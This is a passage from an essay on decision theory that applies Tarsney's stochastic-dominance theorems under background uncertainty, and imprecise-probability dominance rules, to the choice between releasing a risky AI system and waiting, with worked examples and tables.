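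In those examples, the noise is chosen for one particular gamble. When the stakes are limited, the same noise can work for a whole class of gambles. For example, take any two lotteries that pay between −$10 and $10 and whose expected values differ by at least $1. After adding noise from a single distribution with a standard deviation of about $3,000, the lottery with the higher expected value stochastically dominates the other.

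A second theorem applies when the expected values are equal. If A has a smaller variance than B, some independent background noise makes A second-order dominate B, so everyone who dislikes risk and whose expected utilities are well defined weakly prefers A. Suppose A loses $9 with a probability of one in ten and otherwise wins $1, while B wins or loses $5 on a coin flip. Both have an expected value of zero, but A has a standard deviation of $3 and B has one of $5. Without the noise, A does not second-order dominate B, because someone whose main concern is to avoid losing more than $5 would choose B. Variance is usually a crude measure of risk because it ignores the difference between a rare large loss and a frequent small one, but with suitable background noise it correctly ranks gambles with the same expected value for everyone who dislikes risk.

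### What a background cannot do

Background uncertainty never undoes dominance that already exists. Suppose option A dominates option B on simple payoffs. Any particular background payoff raises or lowers both options by the same amount, so A still has at least as good a chance as B of reaching every payoff level. Since this holds for each possible background payoff, it also holds when we average over all of them.

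For the same reason, once background uncertainty has made A dominant, adding further independent uncertainty leaves A dominant. Suppose someone has counted only her uncertainty about human welfare and then adds her uncertainty about animal welfare. If the second uncertainty is independent of everything she has already counted, she may find new dominance relations but will not lose any. Replacing one background with another, however, can remove dominance. For example, a wide background with normal tails can fail to produce dominance where a narrower one with exponential tails succeeds.

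A background also can't make an option with the lower expected value dominate. If A's expected value is lower than B's, the total area under A's advantage curve is negative. The background spreads that area over more levels but does not change the total, so A's advantage must still be negative somewhere. If the two expected values are equal, the total area is zero, and neither option can dominate unless they are the same prospect.

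Background uncertainty can therefore make one option dominate another only if that option already has the higher expected value. A large and uncertain world can't make a cautious choice dominate an alternative with a higher expected value.

### How much spread is enough

The economists' theorem guarantees that some noise will create dominance, but an agent can't choose her background uncertainty. Tarsney instead takes that uncertainty as given and asks which options stochastic dominance will rank under it. He proved one theorem that gives a sufficient condition for dominance and another that gives a necessary condition. He called them the Upper Bound Theorem and the Lower Bound Theorem in 2019, then renamed them the Sufficiency Theorem and the Necessity Theorem in 2020. Tarsney (2025) lists a further paper on moral decisions under background uncertainty, *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming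 in *Noûs*.

For the Sufficiency Theorem, we need three quantities.

- The gains are the area under A's advantage curve where the curve is above zero.
- The losses are the area between the curve and zero where the curve is below zero. The gains minus the losses equal the difference in expected value.
- The variation is the largest ratio between the background's densities at any two points that are closer together than the range of simple payoffs, which runs from the worst payoff of either option to the best.

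By the theorem, A dominates B if the gains divided by the losses exceed the variation.

The Basic Gamble is 50 percentage points more likely than doing nothing to reach any given level above 0 and up to 2, so its gains are 2 × 0.5 = 1. It is 50 points less likely to reach any given level above −1 and up to 0, so its losses are 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The ratio of gains to losses is 2 and the payoffs span three units, which gives the earlier rule that the density must not change by a factor of two within three units.

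The proof of the general theorem follows the same reasoning. Choose any level of total value. A's advantage there depends on the background's density over a stretch no longer than the range of payoffs. Let *m* be the lowest density on that stretch and *r* the variation, so that the highest density is at most *r* × *m*. In the worst case for A, all its gains get the lowest weight and all its losses get the highest. Its overall advantage is then

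*m* × gains − *r* × *m* × losses = *m* × (gains − *r* × losses),

which is positive whenever the ratio of gains to losses exceeds *r*. We chose the level arbitrarily, so A is ahead at every level. (Tarsney's 2019 proof leaves out the factor *m*, but *m* is positive, so the conclusion stands.)

This worst case is often far worse than the actual case, because a real background rarely has its lowest density at all the gains and its highest at all the losses. A can therefore dominate even when the theorem's condition fails. For the Basic Gamble with a Laplace background, the theorem guarantees dominance only when the scale is above about 4.33, but the true threshold is 2.08.

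We can make the variation as close to 1 as we like by stretching the background. If a large-tailed density changes by at most a certain proportion per unit, stretching it to ten times its width divides that maximum rate by ten. Tarsney measures spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. When the interquartile range is ten times the range of simple payoffs, the variation is about 1.15 for a Laplace distribution and about 1.22 for a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no expected value. Gains that exceed losses by about 15% are therefore enough for dominance against the Laplace background, and about 22% is enough against the Cauchy background.

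Tarsney's theorem requires options with finitely many possible payoffs, which the economists' theorem does not. But Tarsney's theorem applies to every large-tailed background that is wide enough, so we do not have to assume that an agent's uncertainty has the special shape the economists constructed.

### Small prizes and enormous ones

Tarsney calculates how close dominance comes to expected value in a variation on the Basic Gamble. The action still causes one death with probability 0.5, but it saves two lives with probability *p* and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive when *p* is above 0.25. Tarsney assumes a Laplace background with a scale of about 166.9, which puts 95% of its probability between −500 and +500 lives. He considers this range implausibly narrow for someone who cares about all the value in the world, and chose it to show how little uncertainty dominance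 requires.

Against this background, the gamble dominates doing nothing when *p* is above about 0.2523. So almost every value of *p* that makes the gamble better in expectation also makes it dominant. A person who accepts nothing stronger than stochastic dominance has to take the gamble when *p* is 0.26, however cautious she is.

Now replace the prize of two lives with a prize of 2,000. The expected value is positive when *p* is above 0.00025, but the gamble dominates only when *p* is above about 0.0030, more than ten times as high. The general formula for a prize of *w* lives is

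*p* > ½ × (e^(1/*b*) − 1) ÷ (1 − e^(−*w*/*b*)),

where *b* is the scale. The numerator comes from the one-unit stretch above a level, where a death does harm, and the denominator from the stretch of *w* units below it, where the prize helps. Tarsney's two cases are the first and fourth rows of the table, and the same formula gives the others.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | *p* needed for a higher expected value | *p* needed for dominance |
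|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.0266 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| 20,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0030 |

The last column stops falling once the prize is much larger than the spread of the background. If the background falls short of a given low level, a prize of 2,000 lives is almost always enough to lift the total over it. Raising the prize to 20,000 therefore barely increases the gamble's chance of reaching that level, although it makes the prize ten times as valuable.

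Tarsney repeats the calculation with a Cauchy background that has the same 95% interval. The thresholds rise to about 0.2597 for the prize of two lives and about 0.0095 for the prize of 2,000. Thin tails were the problem before, but here heavier tails make dominance harder to achieve, because the Cauchy distribution has to concentrate more of its probability in the centre to keep 95% of it within the same limits. Its middle half covers about 79 lives, compared with about 231 for the Laplace distribution, and its density changes much more quickly there. Once the tails are large, the spread of the middle matters more than how heavy the tails are.

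The Necessity Theorem explains why there is a floor for any background. For A to dominate B, A's largest advantage at any level of simple payoff must exceed the largest loss that it causes at any level of total payoff. In symbols, with Δ⁻ for the size of A's disadvantage where it has one and zero elsewhere, A dominates only if

max Δ(*x*) > max ∫ Δ⁻(*x* − *y*) β(*y*) d*y*.

This is because the background averages A's advantages over many levels. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so A's gain at any level of total payoff is at most its largest simple advantage. If A's loss at some level is greater than that, A falls behind there and doesn't dominate.

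In the gamble for 2,000 lives, the largest simple advantage is *p*. The largest loss, about 0.0015, is half the probability that the background lies in the most likely one-unit stretch. So the gamble cannot dominate if *p* is below 0.0015, however large the prize. A *p* of at least 0.0015 is necessary but not sufficient for dominance, and the true threshold is twice as high, about 0.003.

Tarsney also compares saving a small number of lives for certain with a small chance of saving an astronomical number. The long shot can dominate only if its probability is at least roughly the number of lives the sure option saves divided by the interquartile range of the background. For ordinary distributions, this estimate is accurate to within about a factor of two. If the sure option saves 10 lives and the interquartile range is a billion, the long shot needs a probability of around one in a hundred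 million. Below that, dominance leaves the choice open even if the long shot's expected value is vastly greater, which is why Tarsney hopes that dominance can avoid the more troubling implications of maximizing expected value.

### How dominance approaches expected value

These thresholds depend on the width of the background distribution. If we make Tarsney's Laplace distribution a hundred times wider, so that its 95% interval runs from −50,000 to +50,000, the threshold for the prize of 2,000 lives falls from 0.0030 to about 0.00027, just above the expected-value threshold of 0.00025. For the prize of two lives, the dominance and expected-value thresholds become almost equal.

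The same thing happens with any large-tailed background and any pair of options with finitely many payoffs. As the background widens, the variation in the Sufficiency Theorem approaches 1. The ratio of gains to losses is above 1 whenever A has the higher expected value, so A eventually dominates. The economists prove a similar result for any finite list of gambles that have different expected values and don't put too much weight on extreme payoffs. A single background makes each gamble on the list dominate all those with lower expected values.

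Economists already knew that people with smooth utility functions are nearly indifferent to risk when the stakes are very small. Here the stakes only have to be small compared with the background uncertainty. The conclusion also holds for anyone who obeys stochastic dominance, including people who follow Quiggin's rank-dependent theory instead of maximising expected utility.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz use their theorem to derive expected value from other principles. Suppose you can name, for every gamble, the sure amount that you consider equally good. Suppose also that you never name a lower amount for a gamble than for one it dominates, and that you value two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. If A has a higher expected value than B, their theorem provides independent noise Z that makes A + Z dominate B + Z. You must then value A + Z at least as highly as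 B + Z, and since Z adds the same value to both, you must value A at least as highly as B. If we also make the natural requirement that a sure dollar is worth a dollar, the only possible valuation is expected value. A cautious person would reject the premise about sums, because what she would pay for one gamble may depend on which others she already holds. Tarsney's argument doesn't need that premise, but it needs an agent whose actual background uncertainty is wide.

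Stretching the background far enough makes the two rankings agree on any given pair of options with different expected values. But any single background will be too narrow for some pairs, because one option's advantage is too slight or depends on too small a probability. The payoffs of an AI catastrophe could be as large as the value of humanity's entire future, so the background would have to be wider still. Whether anyone's uncertainty is both that wide and independent of the choice is a separate question.

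As dominance comes closer to expected value, it becomes just as sensitive to probabilities. With Tarsney's original background, a person who is sure that *p* is between 0.26 and 0.4 can take the gamble for two lives without settling on a number, because the gamble dominates at every probability in that range. If she can say only that *p* is between 0.2 and 0.3, no background will make either option dominate across the whole range. An option can't dominate when it has the lower expected value, as the gamble does at 0.2 and doing nothing does at 0.3.

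## Whether the needed background uncertainty exists in AI decisions

Tarsney's theorems help a company choose between releasing an AI system and waiting only if four assumptions hold. The value of its choice must add to the value of everything else. The company's uncertainty about everything else must have large tails, be wide compared with what the AI system puts at stake, and be independent of how the system turns out. Tarsney makes a good case for large tails. Width and independence are much harder to establish for AI than for ordinary decisions.

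### Why distant lives could matter

Anyone who values the world by its total welfare meets the additive assumption. So does someone who also cares about keeping promises, if a kept promise adds a fixed amount to the value of her action. She can even think that an extra life matters less in a world that already has many, because dominance depends only on the order of the totals. But the assumption fails for someone who cares about average welfare. For her, the value of adding a happy person depends on how well off everyone else is, so she can't separate the payoff from the background.

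Even where value is additive, the theorems imply that whether a company should release an AI system may depend on how uncertain the company is about creatures in galaxies it can neither observe nor affect. Tarsney grants that this is counterintuitive and uses a story to try to make it seem less so.

In a hypothetical case, Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist, and he will make only one choice. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and a 90% chance of none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years, but neither option stochastically dominates the other, and Tarsney thinks either choice is permissible.

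Methuselah's universe now also contains a box. After he has chosen, the box will draw a random number from a Cauchy distribution centred at zero with a scale of 10,000. He will receive that many extra years of happy life, or of unhappy life if the number is negative. Happy and unhappy years cancel out.

Methuselah wanted the sure option because it guaranteed him 100 happy years. With the box, it no longer does. His chance of getting at least 100 happy years is 50% if he takes the sure option and about 50.2% if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total, so it stochastically dominates the sure option, even though the box has nothing to do with his choice.

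For a utilitarian, the unknown welfare of everyone else plays the same role as the box. A critic could reply that it makes sense for Methuselah to care about the sum of his years because they all belong to one life, whereas nobody lives the sum of all the welfare in the universe. This is a fair objection to adding up welfare across different people, but someone who accepts the adding has little reason to treat the two cases differently.

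### How strong the case for large tails is

Tarsney gives three arguments that our uncertainty about the world's total value has large tails. One compares the probabilities a person assigns to two total values one unit apart. The ratio between these probabilities is bounded if her tails are large, but grows without limit as the values become more extreme if her tails are thinner. Tarsney objects that a person with thin tails would find a value of about minus 19 trillion vastly more probable than the value one unit below it, though she has no evidence that favours either.

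The objection is right about the limit, but the example exaggerates how soon the problem appears. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a billion lives, those two neighbours differ in probability by about 0.002%. Neighbours differ by a factor of two only about 700 million standard deviations from the centre. Few people have any opinion about probabilities that far out, so the argument gives them little reason to reject thin tails and no reason to accept them.

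A more concrete argument starts from the size of the universe. The part we can observe contains somewhere between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies, but the whole is many times larger and has no known upper limit. Tarsney borrows a probability distribution that the cosmologists Vardanyan and colleagues call the astronomer's prior. It assumes that the universe is finite and treats every degree of curvature up to a maximum as equally likely. Curvature shrinks with the square of the radius, while volume grows with the cube, so the probability that the volume exceeds *v* is proportional to *v*^(−2/3). There is a 1% chance that the universe has at least a thousand times the minimum volume, and a 0.01% chance that it has at least a million times the minimum. An exponential tail would shrink far faster. Observations can't rule out these very large universes, because our instruments can't distinguish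 a very slight curvature from none.

Tarsney needs two more assumptions to get from the size of the universe to its value. The number of inhabitants per galaxy must not fall so much in larger universes that it cancels out the effect of size, and average welfare must have some chance of being positive and some of being negative. Both assumptions seem reasonable. The second is needed because dominance has to hold at very low levels of value as well as very high ones, so the negative tail has to be large too.

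Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that our evidence plausibly supports giving the value of humanity's future a distribution with no defined expected value, such as a Cauchy distribution. Such heavy tails would be further support if they were only in the background uncertainty, but humanity's future is part of what is at stake in the AI decision. The theorems don't apply to stakes with such heavy tails, because Tarsney allows only finitely many simple payoffs and the economists' theorem requires finite expected values.

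Finally, someone who is unsure which distribution is right has to average the candidates, and the heaviest-tailed candidate determines the average far enough into the tails. So her overall distribution has large tails unless she is certain that every large-tailed candidate is wrong.

A small amount of doubt about the background distribution can change whether an option dominates. The Basic Gamble, which either saves two lives or causes one death, doesn't dominate doing nothing against a normal background with a standard deviation of 10. But it does if we give 1% credence to a Laplace background with a scale of 10 and leave the other 99% on the normal one.

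But a credence of one in a million isn't enough for the gamble to dominate. The average still has large tails, because the Laplace distribution accounts for most of the density beyond about 63 lives below the centre. Closer to the centre, the density rises too steeply, and the gamble is less likely than the alternative to reach at least levels around −54. Doubt about the right distribution therefore guarantees large tails, which is all Tarsney infers from it, but it doesn't guarantee dominance in any particular choice.

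### How large the stakes are beside the background

Tarsney suggests a billion lives as a conservative figure for the width of the middle half of our uncertainty about the universe. The stakes are tiny by comparison when a hospital chooses between two treatments, but a company deciding whether to release a system that might kill everyone is putting about 8 billion lives at risk.

Under the Sufficiency Theorem, an option dominates if the ratio of its gains to its losses exceeds the factor by which the background's density varies over the range of payoffs, *R*. For a Laplace background with scale *b*, this factor is up to e^(*R*/*b*). If the middle half of the distribution spans a billion lives, *b* is about 0.72 billion, so with 8 billion lives at stake the factor is about 65,500. For a Cauchy background with a scale *s* much smaller than *R*, the factor is roughly (*R*/*s*)². With the same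 middle half, *s* is 0.5 billion and the factor is about 256.

The theorem's condition is stricter than it has to be, so it's worth working out the exact thresholds in an invented case. Suppose an action kills all 8 billion people with probability *q* and otherwise does as much good as saving 80 million lives. The alternative is to do nothing. With *L* for the loss, *g* for the gain and a Laplace background of scale *b*,

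- the action dominates if *q*/(1 − *q*) < (1 − e^(−*g*/*b*)) ÷ (e^(*L*/*b*) − 1), and
- doing nothing dominates if *q*/(1 − *q*) > (e^(*g*/*b*) − 1) ÷ (1 − e^(−*L*/*b*)).

Between the two thresholds, neither option dominates. Expected value favours the action when *q* is below 0.99%.

| Width of the background's middle half | The action dominates if *q* is below | Doing nothing dominates if *q* is above |
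|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | 0.00016% | 10.5% |
| 10 billion lives | 0.54% | 1.64% |
| 100 billion lives | 0.94% | 1.05% |
| 1 trillion lives | 0.98% | 1.00% |

With Tarsney's conservative figure for background uncertainty, dominance is almost useless here. It leaves the choice unsettled at any risk between about one in 600,000 and one in ten, a range that includes the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If the background uncertainty is a thousand times wider, dominance gives almost exactly the same results as expected value.

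Background uncertainty a trillion lives wide is not outlandish for someone who counts all welfare everywhere. Around 100 billion humans and far more animals have lived, and we don't know whether their lives were good on balance. But a person who counts all of them will usually count future generations too, which raises the stakes far above 8 billion lives. If she accepts Bostrom's figure of 10^52 possible future lives, even a heavy-tailed Cauchy background whose middle half spans a billion lives has a density that varies by a factor of more than 10^86 over the range of payoffs.

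She could reply that her background is also astronomically wide. If humanity could fill many galaxies, so could other civilisations. Suppose many exist, each with a future as uncertain as ours and independent of the rest. The spread of their combined value grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred would give a background about ten times as wide as our own stakes. A universe many times larger than the part we see might easily contain a hundred.

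The universe might also contain no other life. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that we are alone, half of her probability lies in a range of values that is tiny compared with the stakes. In nearly all the cases where we are alone, a catastrophe would pull the total below a level just under that range, while a success would make no difference at that level because the total is already above it. If the other half of her probability follows a Laplace distribution whose middle half is ten times as wide as the stakes, a risky action would need gains about 15 times its losses to dominate doing nothing. If she were sure that we are not alone, gains 15% larger than losses would be enough. So for anyone who cares about the far future, dominance depends heavily on whether there is life elsewhere.

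### Facts that affect both AI and the background

A superintelligence that spread through space could change much of the universe that is reachable from Earth. Anything it might change belongs to the simple payoff, which leaves only the past and the unreachable regions as background. Its ability to spread therefore raises the stakes while shrinking the background.

Another problem is that the background payoff may not be independent of the simple payoff, because both may depend on facts we don't know, such as which beings are conscious and how much their welfare matters. If digital minds matter a great deal, for instance, both the stakes of the decision and the value of distant civilisations may be much larger.

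This isn't always harmful. If option A dominates option B however the shared fact turns out, and the choice doesn't influence that fact, then A also dominates B overall. In each case, A has at least as good a chance as B of reaching any given level of value, and averaging over the cases can't reverse that.

If all welfare mattered 100 times as much as we think, the payoffs in the Basic Gamble would be 200 and −100 instead of 2 and −1, but the scale of its Laplace background would also rise, from 10 to 1,000. The stakes would be the same size relative to the background, so the gamble dominates either way.

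A shared fact can undermine the argument from averaging if it accounts for most of the background uncertainty. Suppose someone's background uncertainty is wide mainly because she doesn't know whether insects are conscious, and the answer would also change the stakes of her choice. To use the argument, she has to imagine the question settled and check whether enough uncertainty remains. If it doesn't, the argument no longer guarantees dominance.

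That argument fails if the shared fact also determines which option is better, however much spread remains. The difficulty of alignment might be such a fact. If alignment is very hard, releasing a system now probably ends badly, and civilisations elsewhere have probably suffered the same kind of disaster. The rest of the universe would then tend to be at its worst in the same cases where the release fails.

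Suppose we change the Basic Gamble so that the action causes one death if alignment is hard and saves two lives if it is easy, with a 50% chance of each. The action still dominates if the Laplace background of scale 10 has the same centre in both cases, but not if the centre is more than about 5.4 lives lower when alignment is hard. That limit is about two-fifths of the width of the background's middle half, and for this gamble it can never exceed half of that width, however wide the background is. Nobody knows how strongly the fate of distant civilisations is correlated with ours, but anyone who thinks alignment is hard for general reasons should expect some correlation.

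### What a single thin-tailed background does

If the background uncertainty is normally distributed, neither option dominates in a choice between doing nothing and a gamble that could bring either a gain or a loss. The gamble fails to dominate for the same reason as the Basic Gamble. At a distance *d* below the centre, the density of a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* rises by a factor of about e^(*d*/*σ*²) per unit towards the centre, so far enough down, even a very unlikely loss raises the chance of a very bad total by more than the possible gain lowers it. Doing nothing doesn't dominate either, because far enough above the centre the gamble gives a higher chance of a very good total.

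If the action that might kill everyone carries a risk of only 0.1%, its gains are ten times its losses. With a normal background whose middle half is a trillion lives wide, the action is more likely than the alternative to reach any given total down to about 330 standard deviations below the centre. Below that level it is less likely to, so it fails to dominate, even though the chance of a total that low is less than one in 10^24,000.

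This is a serious obstacle for anyone who uses a credal set. One option unanimously dominates another when it dominates under every member of the set. If even one member has a normal background, neither the gamble nor doing nothing can unanimously dominate the other. Only options that already dominate on their simple payoffs avoid this problem.

The natural defence is Tarsney's argument from averaging. A reasonable person wouldn't give zero credence to every large-tailed distribution, so perhaps her credal set shouldn't include a purely normal background. But the set may still include members that give large tails a credence of one in a million or less, and the Basic Gamble showed that such credences can be too small. She would need some minimum credence for wide, large-tailed backgrounds, and it's hard to see what evidence could determine that minimum.

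### Ignoring very small violations

It seems perverse for a decision to depend on levels of value with a probability below one in 10^24,000. Leshno and Levy (2002) address a similar problem in finance in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*. They imagine a choice between a sure dollar and a 99% chance of a million dollars. Neither option dominates, because someone who places no value on money beyond the first dollar would take the sure dollar. They doubt that any such person exists, and they propose a weaker relation, almost stochastic dominance, that disregards such preferences.

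*Almost Dominance* (2023) defines the term using the area between two options' cumulative curves. The better option almost dominates the other if the share of that area where it is behind is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε. In the million-dollar example, the gamble is behind by one percentage point over a range of one dollar and ahead by 99 points over the rest of the million, so the share is about one in 100 million. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) uses this share to measure how far a pair of options is from strict dominance.

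The choice of ε determines whose preferences the rule covers: those of everyone for whom an extra unit of payoff is never worth more than 1/ε − 1 times as much at one level of payoff as at another. The rule closely resembles the Sufficiency Theorem because both require the gains to outweigh the losses by some factor. In the theorem that factor is the variation in the background's density, and here it is the variation in what an extra unit is worth to the agent.

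Almost dominance removes the problem of thin tails, provided that the background is wide. In the AI example with a 0.1% risk and no background, the action is behind in about 9% of the area, so it almost dominates only for people whose valuation of an extra life varies by less than a factor of ten. Once we add the normal background, the action is behind only at levels 330 standard deviations below the centre. Their share of the area is so small that almost any tolerance above zero would be enough.

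Somebody still has to choose ε. Leshno and Levy admit that the choice is subjective, and suggest raising the top prize of a gamble until, say, 95% of experimental subjects choose it. That might be good enough for financial advice, but it is a poor way to decide whether to risk everyone's life, because the other 5% would bear the risk too, and their unusual caution may be exactly what is in dispute.

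The rule also has a technical problem that matters more here than in finance, because the total value of the universe has no known upper limit. Many cautious people have utility functions on which the value of an extra unit falls towards zero as the total grows. The rule excludes all of these functions for every ε above zero, because it allows the value of an extra unit to vary only by a finite factor. We could restrict the rule to a finite range of totals, but then someone would have to choose the range as well.

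Later work has fixed and extended these rules. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's theorem about people who dislike risk, and supplies a corrected definition. *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026), which covers positive payoffs, limits how much a person may like risk but not how much she may dislike it. Such a rule can rank doing nothing above a gamble, because it can exclude the risk-lovers who would object. It can't rank a gamble with a worse worst case above doing nothing, because it still includes the most cautious people. Applied to AI, it could support a pause in some cases, but not taking a new risk of catastrophe.

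### Infinite worlds and people alive today

The argument so far assumes that the universe contains a finite amount of value. That amount may well be infinite, and Tarsney calls this the most serious objection to his argument from the size of the universe. In the bleakest version, the world already contains infinite value or disvalue, so no finite good we do changes the total.

Stochastic dominance can handle infinite values better than expected value can. Suppose there is a 45% chance of infinite value, a 45% chance of infinite disvalue, and a 10% chance of a finite world in which one option yields 10 and another yields 11. Both expected values are undefined, but the option that yields 11 still dominates because the infinite outcomes are equally likely either way. In general, if a choice can't change the chances of the infinite outcomes, we can set them aside and compare the options as if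 the world were finite. Tarsney extends this to worlds with infinite amounts of both good and bad by treating those worlds as incomparable with everything else.

The method stops working if AI might change the chances of an infinite outcome. If releasing a system made infinite value even slightly more likely, waiting could not dominate, whatever its other merits. There may be better ways to rank infinite worlds, but philosophers haven't agreed on one. If the right theory only ranks such worlds, without measuring how much better one is than another, we could still test for dominance among them. But we couldn't add a simple payoff to a background payoff, so the theorems about background uncertainty would not apply.

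People who care only about those alive today don't have to deal with infinite worlds or astronomical stakes, but they have very little background uncertainty left. Tarsney argues that even a person who cares only about her own welfare should have uncertainty with large tails, since she too is unsure which distribution is right. But large tails don't make her uncertainty wide. If an AI system kills everyone now alive, it also takes away whatever good or bad their futures held for unrelated reasons, so those futures don't count as independent background. Only the lives already lived remain, and uncertainty about how good those were is unlikely to be much wider than a few billion lives. That puts people with this view in the top two rows of the table, where dominance leaves a wide range of risks undecided. Bostrom's case against long delays counts only people now alive, so those it is most likely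 to persuade will get little help from background uncertainty.

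## Dominance when probabilities are known only within ranges

Tarsney's theorems require exact probabilities even when the background is wide. Each theorem uses one probability for every simple payoff and one density for the background. Tarsney makes this assumption in the first footnote of his paper, where he sets aside the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. A company whose credal set runs from 1% to 3% can't supply exact probabilities, so it needs a further argument before it can use the results.

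A credal set gives each option a set of probability distributions, one for each member of the credal set. *Ignacio Montes’ PhD thesis on Comparison of alternatives under Uncertainty and imprecision* (2014) interprets such a set of distributions as a lack of knowledge, where one distribution is the true one and the agent knows only that the set contains it. To extend dominance to credal sets, we have to decide when one set of distributions dominates another.

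### Six ways to compare two sets

Montes, Miranda and Montes define six versions of stochastic dominance for sets of distributions in *Stochastic dominance with imprecise information*. Each version pairs distributions from option A's set with distributions from option B's and tests the pairs for ordinary dominance, counting ties as passes. The versions differ in which pairs must pass.

| Condition for A to dominate B | What it compares |
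|---|---|
| Every distribution of A dominates every distribution of B | A's worst case with B's best |
| One distribution of A dominates every distribution of B | Best cases |
| For each distribution of B, some distribution of A dominates it | Best cases |
| Some distribution of A dominates some distribution of B | A's best case with B's worst |
| Every distribution of A dominates one particular distribution of B | Worst cases |
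| Each distribution of A dominates some distribution of B | Worst cases |

The best-case and worst-case comparisons each have two versions because a set may have no single best or worst distribution. If the cumulative curves of its two most promising distributions cross, for example, neither dominates the other.

These conditions can give opposite rankings. In an example from Montes and colleagues, rescaled here to dollars, option A pays either a certain $0 or a certain $100, and the evidence doesn't settle which. Option B pays a certain $50. A has the better best case, and B has the better worst case. Neither option dominates if every pair has to pass, but each dominates the other if one pair is enough.

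The same reversal occurs in real data on inequality, where a more even distribution counts as better. The richest fifth held about 36% of the total in Japan, 37% in each of Finland, Norway and Sweden, and 48% in China. Japan's whole distribution dominates those of the three Nordic countries, which all dominate China's. A group of Japan, China and India therefore has a better best case than the Nordic group but a worse worst case.

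Nothing in the evidence favours comparing best cases over comparing worst cases. That choice depends on whether the agent is an optimist or a pessimist, a kind of disagreement that dominance was supposed to make irrelevant. The condition on every pair avoids this disagreement but has a serious drawback.

One can often apply these tests using only the outer bounds of each set. A probability box, or p-box, consists of two curves that give the lowest and highest cumulative probability that any distribution in the set assigns at each level of payoff. Lower cumulative curves are better, so the lower bound shows the option at its best. Every distribution of A dominates every distribution of B exactly when A's upper bound never rises above B's lower bound. For the other five conditions, comparing the right pair of bounds can show that dominance fails but can't always show that it holds, because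 a bound may take its values at different payoff levels from different distributions and so may not itself belong to the set.

### What the two options have in common

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which between 30 and 70 are red and the rest are black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. One ticket pays $100 if the first ball is red, and another pays $90 if the second ball is red. The $100 ticket dominates however many balls are red, because both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $90 and only the first can pay $100.

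Comparing outer bounds fails to show that the $100 ticket dominates the $90 ticket. The chance of getting at least $90 is between 30% and 70% for both tickets, so the $100 ticket's lowest chance is well below the $90 ticket's highest. But this compares the $100 ticket in an urn with 30 red balls to the $90 ticket in an urn with 70, when both tickets depend on the same urn.

We can instead compare the options under one member of the credal set at a time. *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) credits this approach to *Decision making with imprecise probabilities and utilities* (Montes, Miranda and Montes, 2014). The $100 ticket dominates under every possible mix of balls. Any option that passes the test on outer bounds also passes this one, but the $100 ticket passes only this one, so the test on outer bounds ranks fewer options.

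The two tests give the same result when the options share no relevant uncertainty. According to Jansen and colleagues, the exact condition is that, for every payoff level, some member of the credal set gives one option its lowest chance of reaching that level and the other its highest. The condition would hold if the $90 ticket depended on a second urn with its own unknown mix. The first urn might then have 30 red balls while the second had 70, and the $100 ticket would no longer be the better choice under every member of the set.

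Comparing worst cases with worst cases and best cases with best cases creates the opposite problem. Suppose the urn has between 35 and 70 red balls, and two tickets pay $100, one on red and one on black. The chance of winning is 35% to 70% on red and 30% to 65% on black, so red has the better worst case and the better best case. This comparison would therefore rank red above black. But if there are 35 red balls, black wins 65% of the time, so black is the better bet under part of the credal set.

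The outcomes of releasing an AI system and of waiting also depend on the same facts, such as how hard alignment is. It makes no sense to compare releasing in a world where alignment is hard with waiting in a world where it is easy.

### Dominance under every member of the credal set

Unanimous dominance requires A to stochastically dominate B under every member of the credal set, though the payoff level at which A is strictly ahead may differ between members. Applying the 1969 theorem about expected utility to each member separately shows that A unanimously dominates B exactly when A has the higher expected utility for every member and every increasing utility function. Jansen and colleagues use this expected-utility condition to define their version, which allows ties. If A unanimously dominates B, two people who choose different probabilities from the credal set and have different attitudes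 to risk will therefore both prefer A.

They will also prefer A if they average the members, because an option that is better under every member is better under any average of them. Someone who reduces her credal set to a single best guess will therefore still prefer A.

This also makes the test practical, because we need to check only the extreme members, the ones that aren't averages of others. For the urn, these are the mixes with 30 and with 70 red balls. Jansen and colleagues turn the check into a short list of linear programs (a standard kind of optimisation problem), one for each extreme member.

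We can extend Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem in the same way, by requiring its conditions to hold under every member of the set. This needs no new mathematics, but the theorem then applies only if its conditions hold even under the least favourable member.

### Choosing among unranked options

Unanimous dominance will often leave several options undominated. An agent who has settled on one utility function can use three other rules for credal sets.

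- Interval dominance rules out an option if some alternative's lowest expected utility is above the option's highest.
- Maximality rules out an option if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every member.
- E-admissibility rules out an option unless it has the highest expected utility under at least one member.

We can see how they differ by adding more tickets to the earlier example of the urn with 30 to 70 red balls. The utility of each payoff is its value in dollars.

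| Ticket | Expected payoff | Unanimous dominance permits it | Interval dominance permits it | Maximality permits it | E-admissibility permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if red | $30 to $70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $100 if black | $30 to $70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $45 for certain | $45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $90 if red | $27 to $63 | No | Yes | No | No |
| $120 with a known chance of one in four | $30 | Yes | No | No | No |

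Interval dominance has the same weakness as the test on outer bounds. It permits the $90 ticket because it does not take into account that the $100 ticket depends on the same urn.

The sure $45 is never the best choice, because whatever the urn contains, at least one of the two $100 tickets is worth $50 or more. E-admissibility therefore excludes it. Maximality allows it, because neither ticket is better than $45 for every possible mix. I think maximality is more sensible here.

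The sure $45 is a hedge with the highest guaranteed expected payoff of the five, so it will appeal to anyone who dislikes betting on unknown odds.

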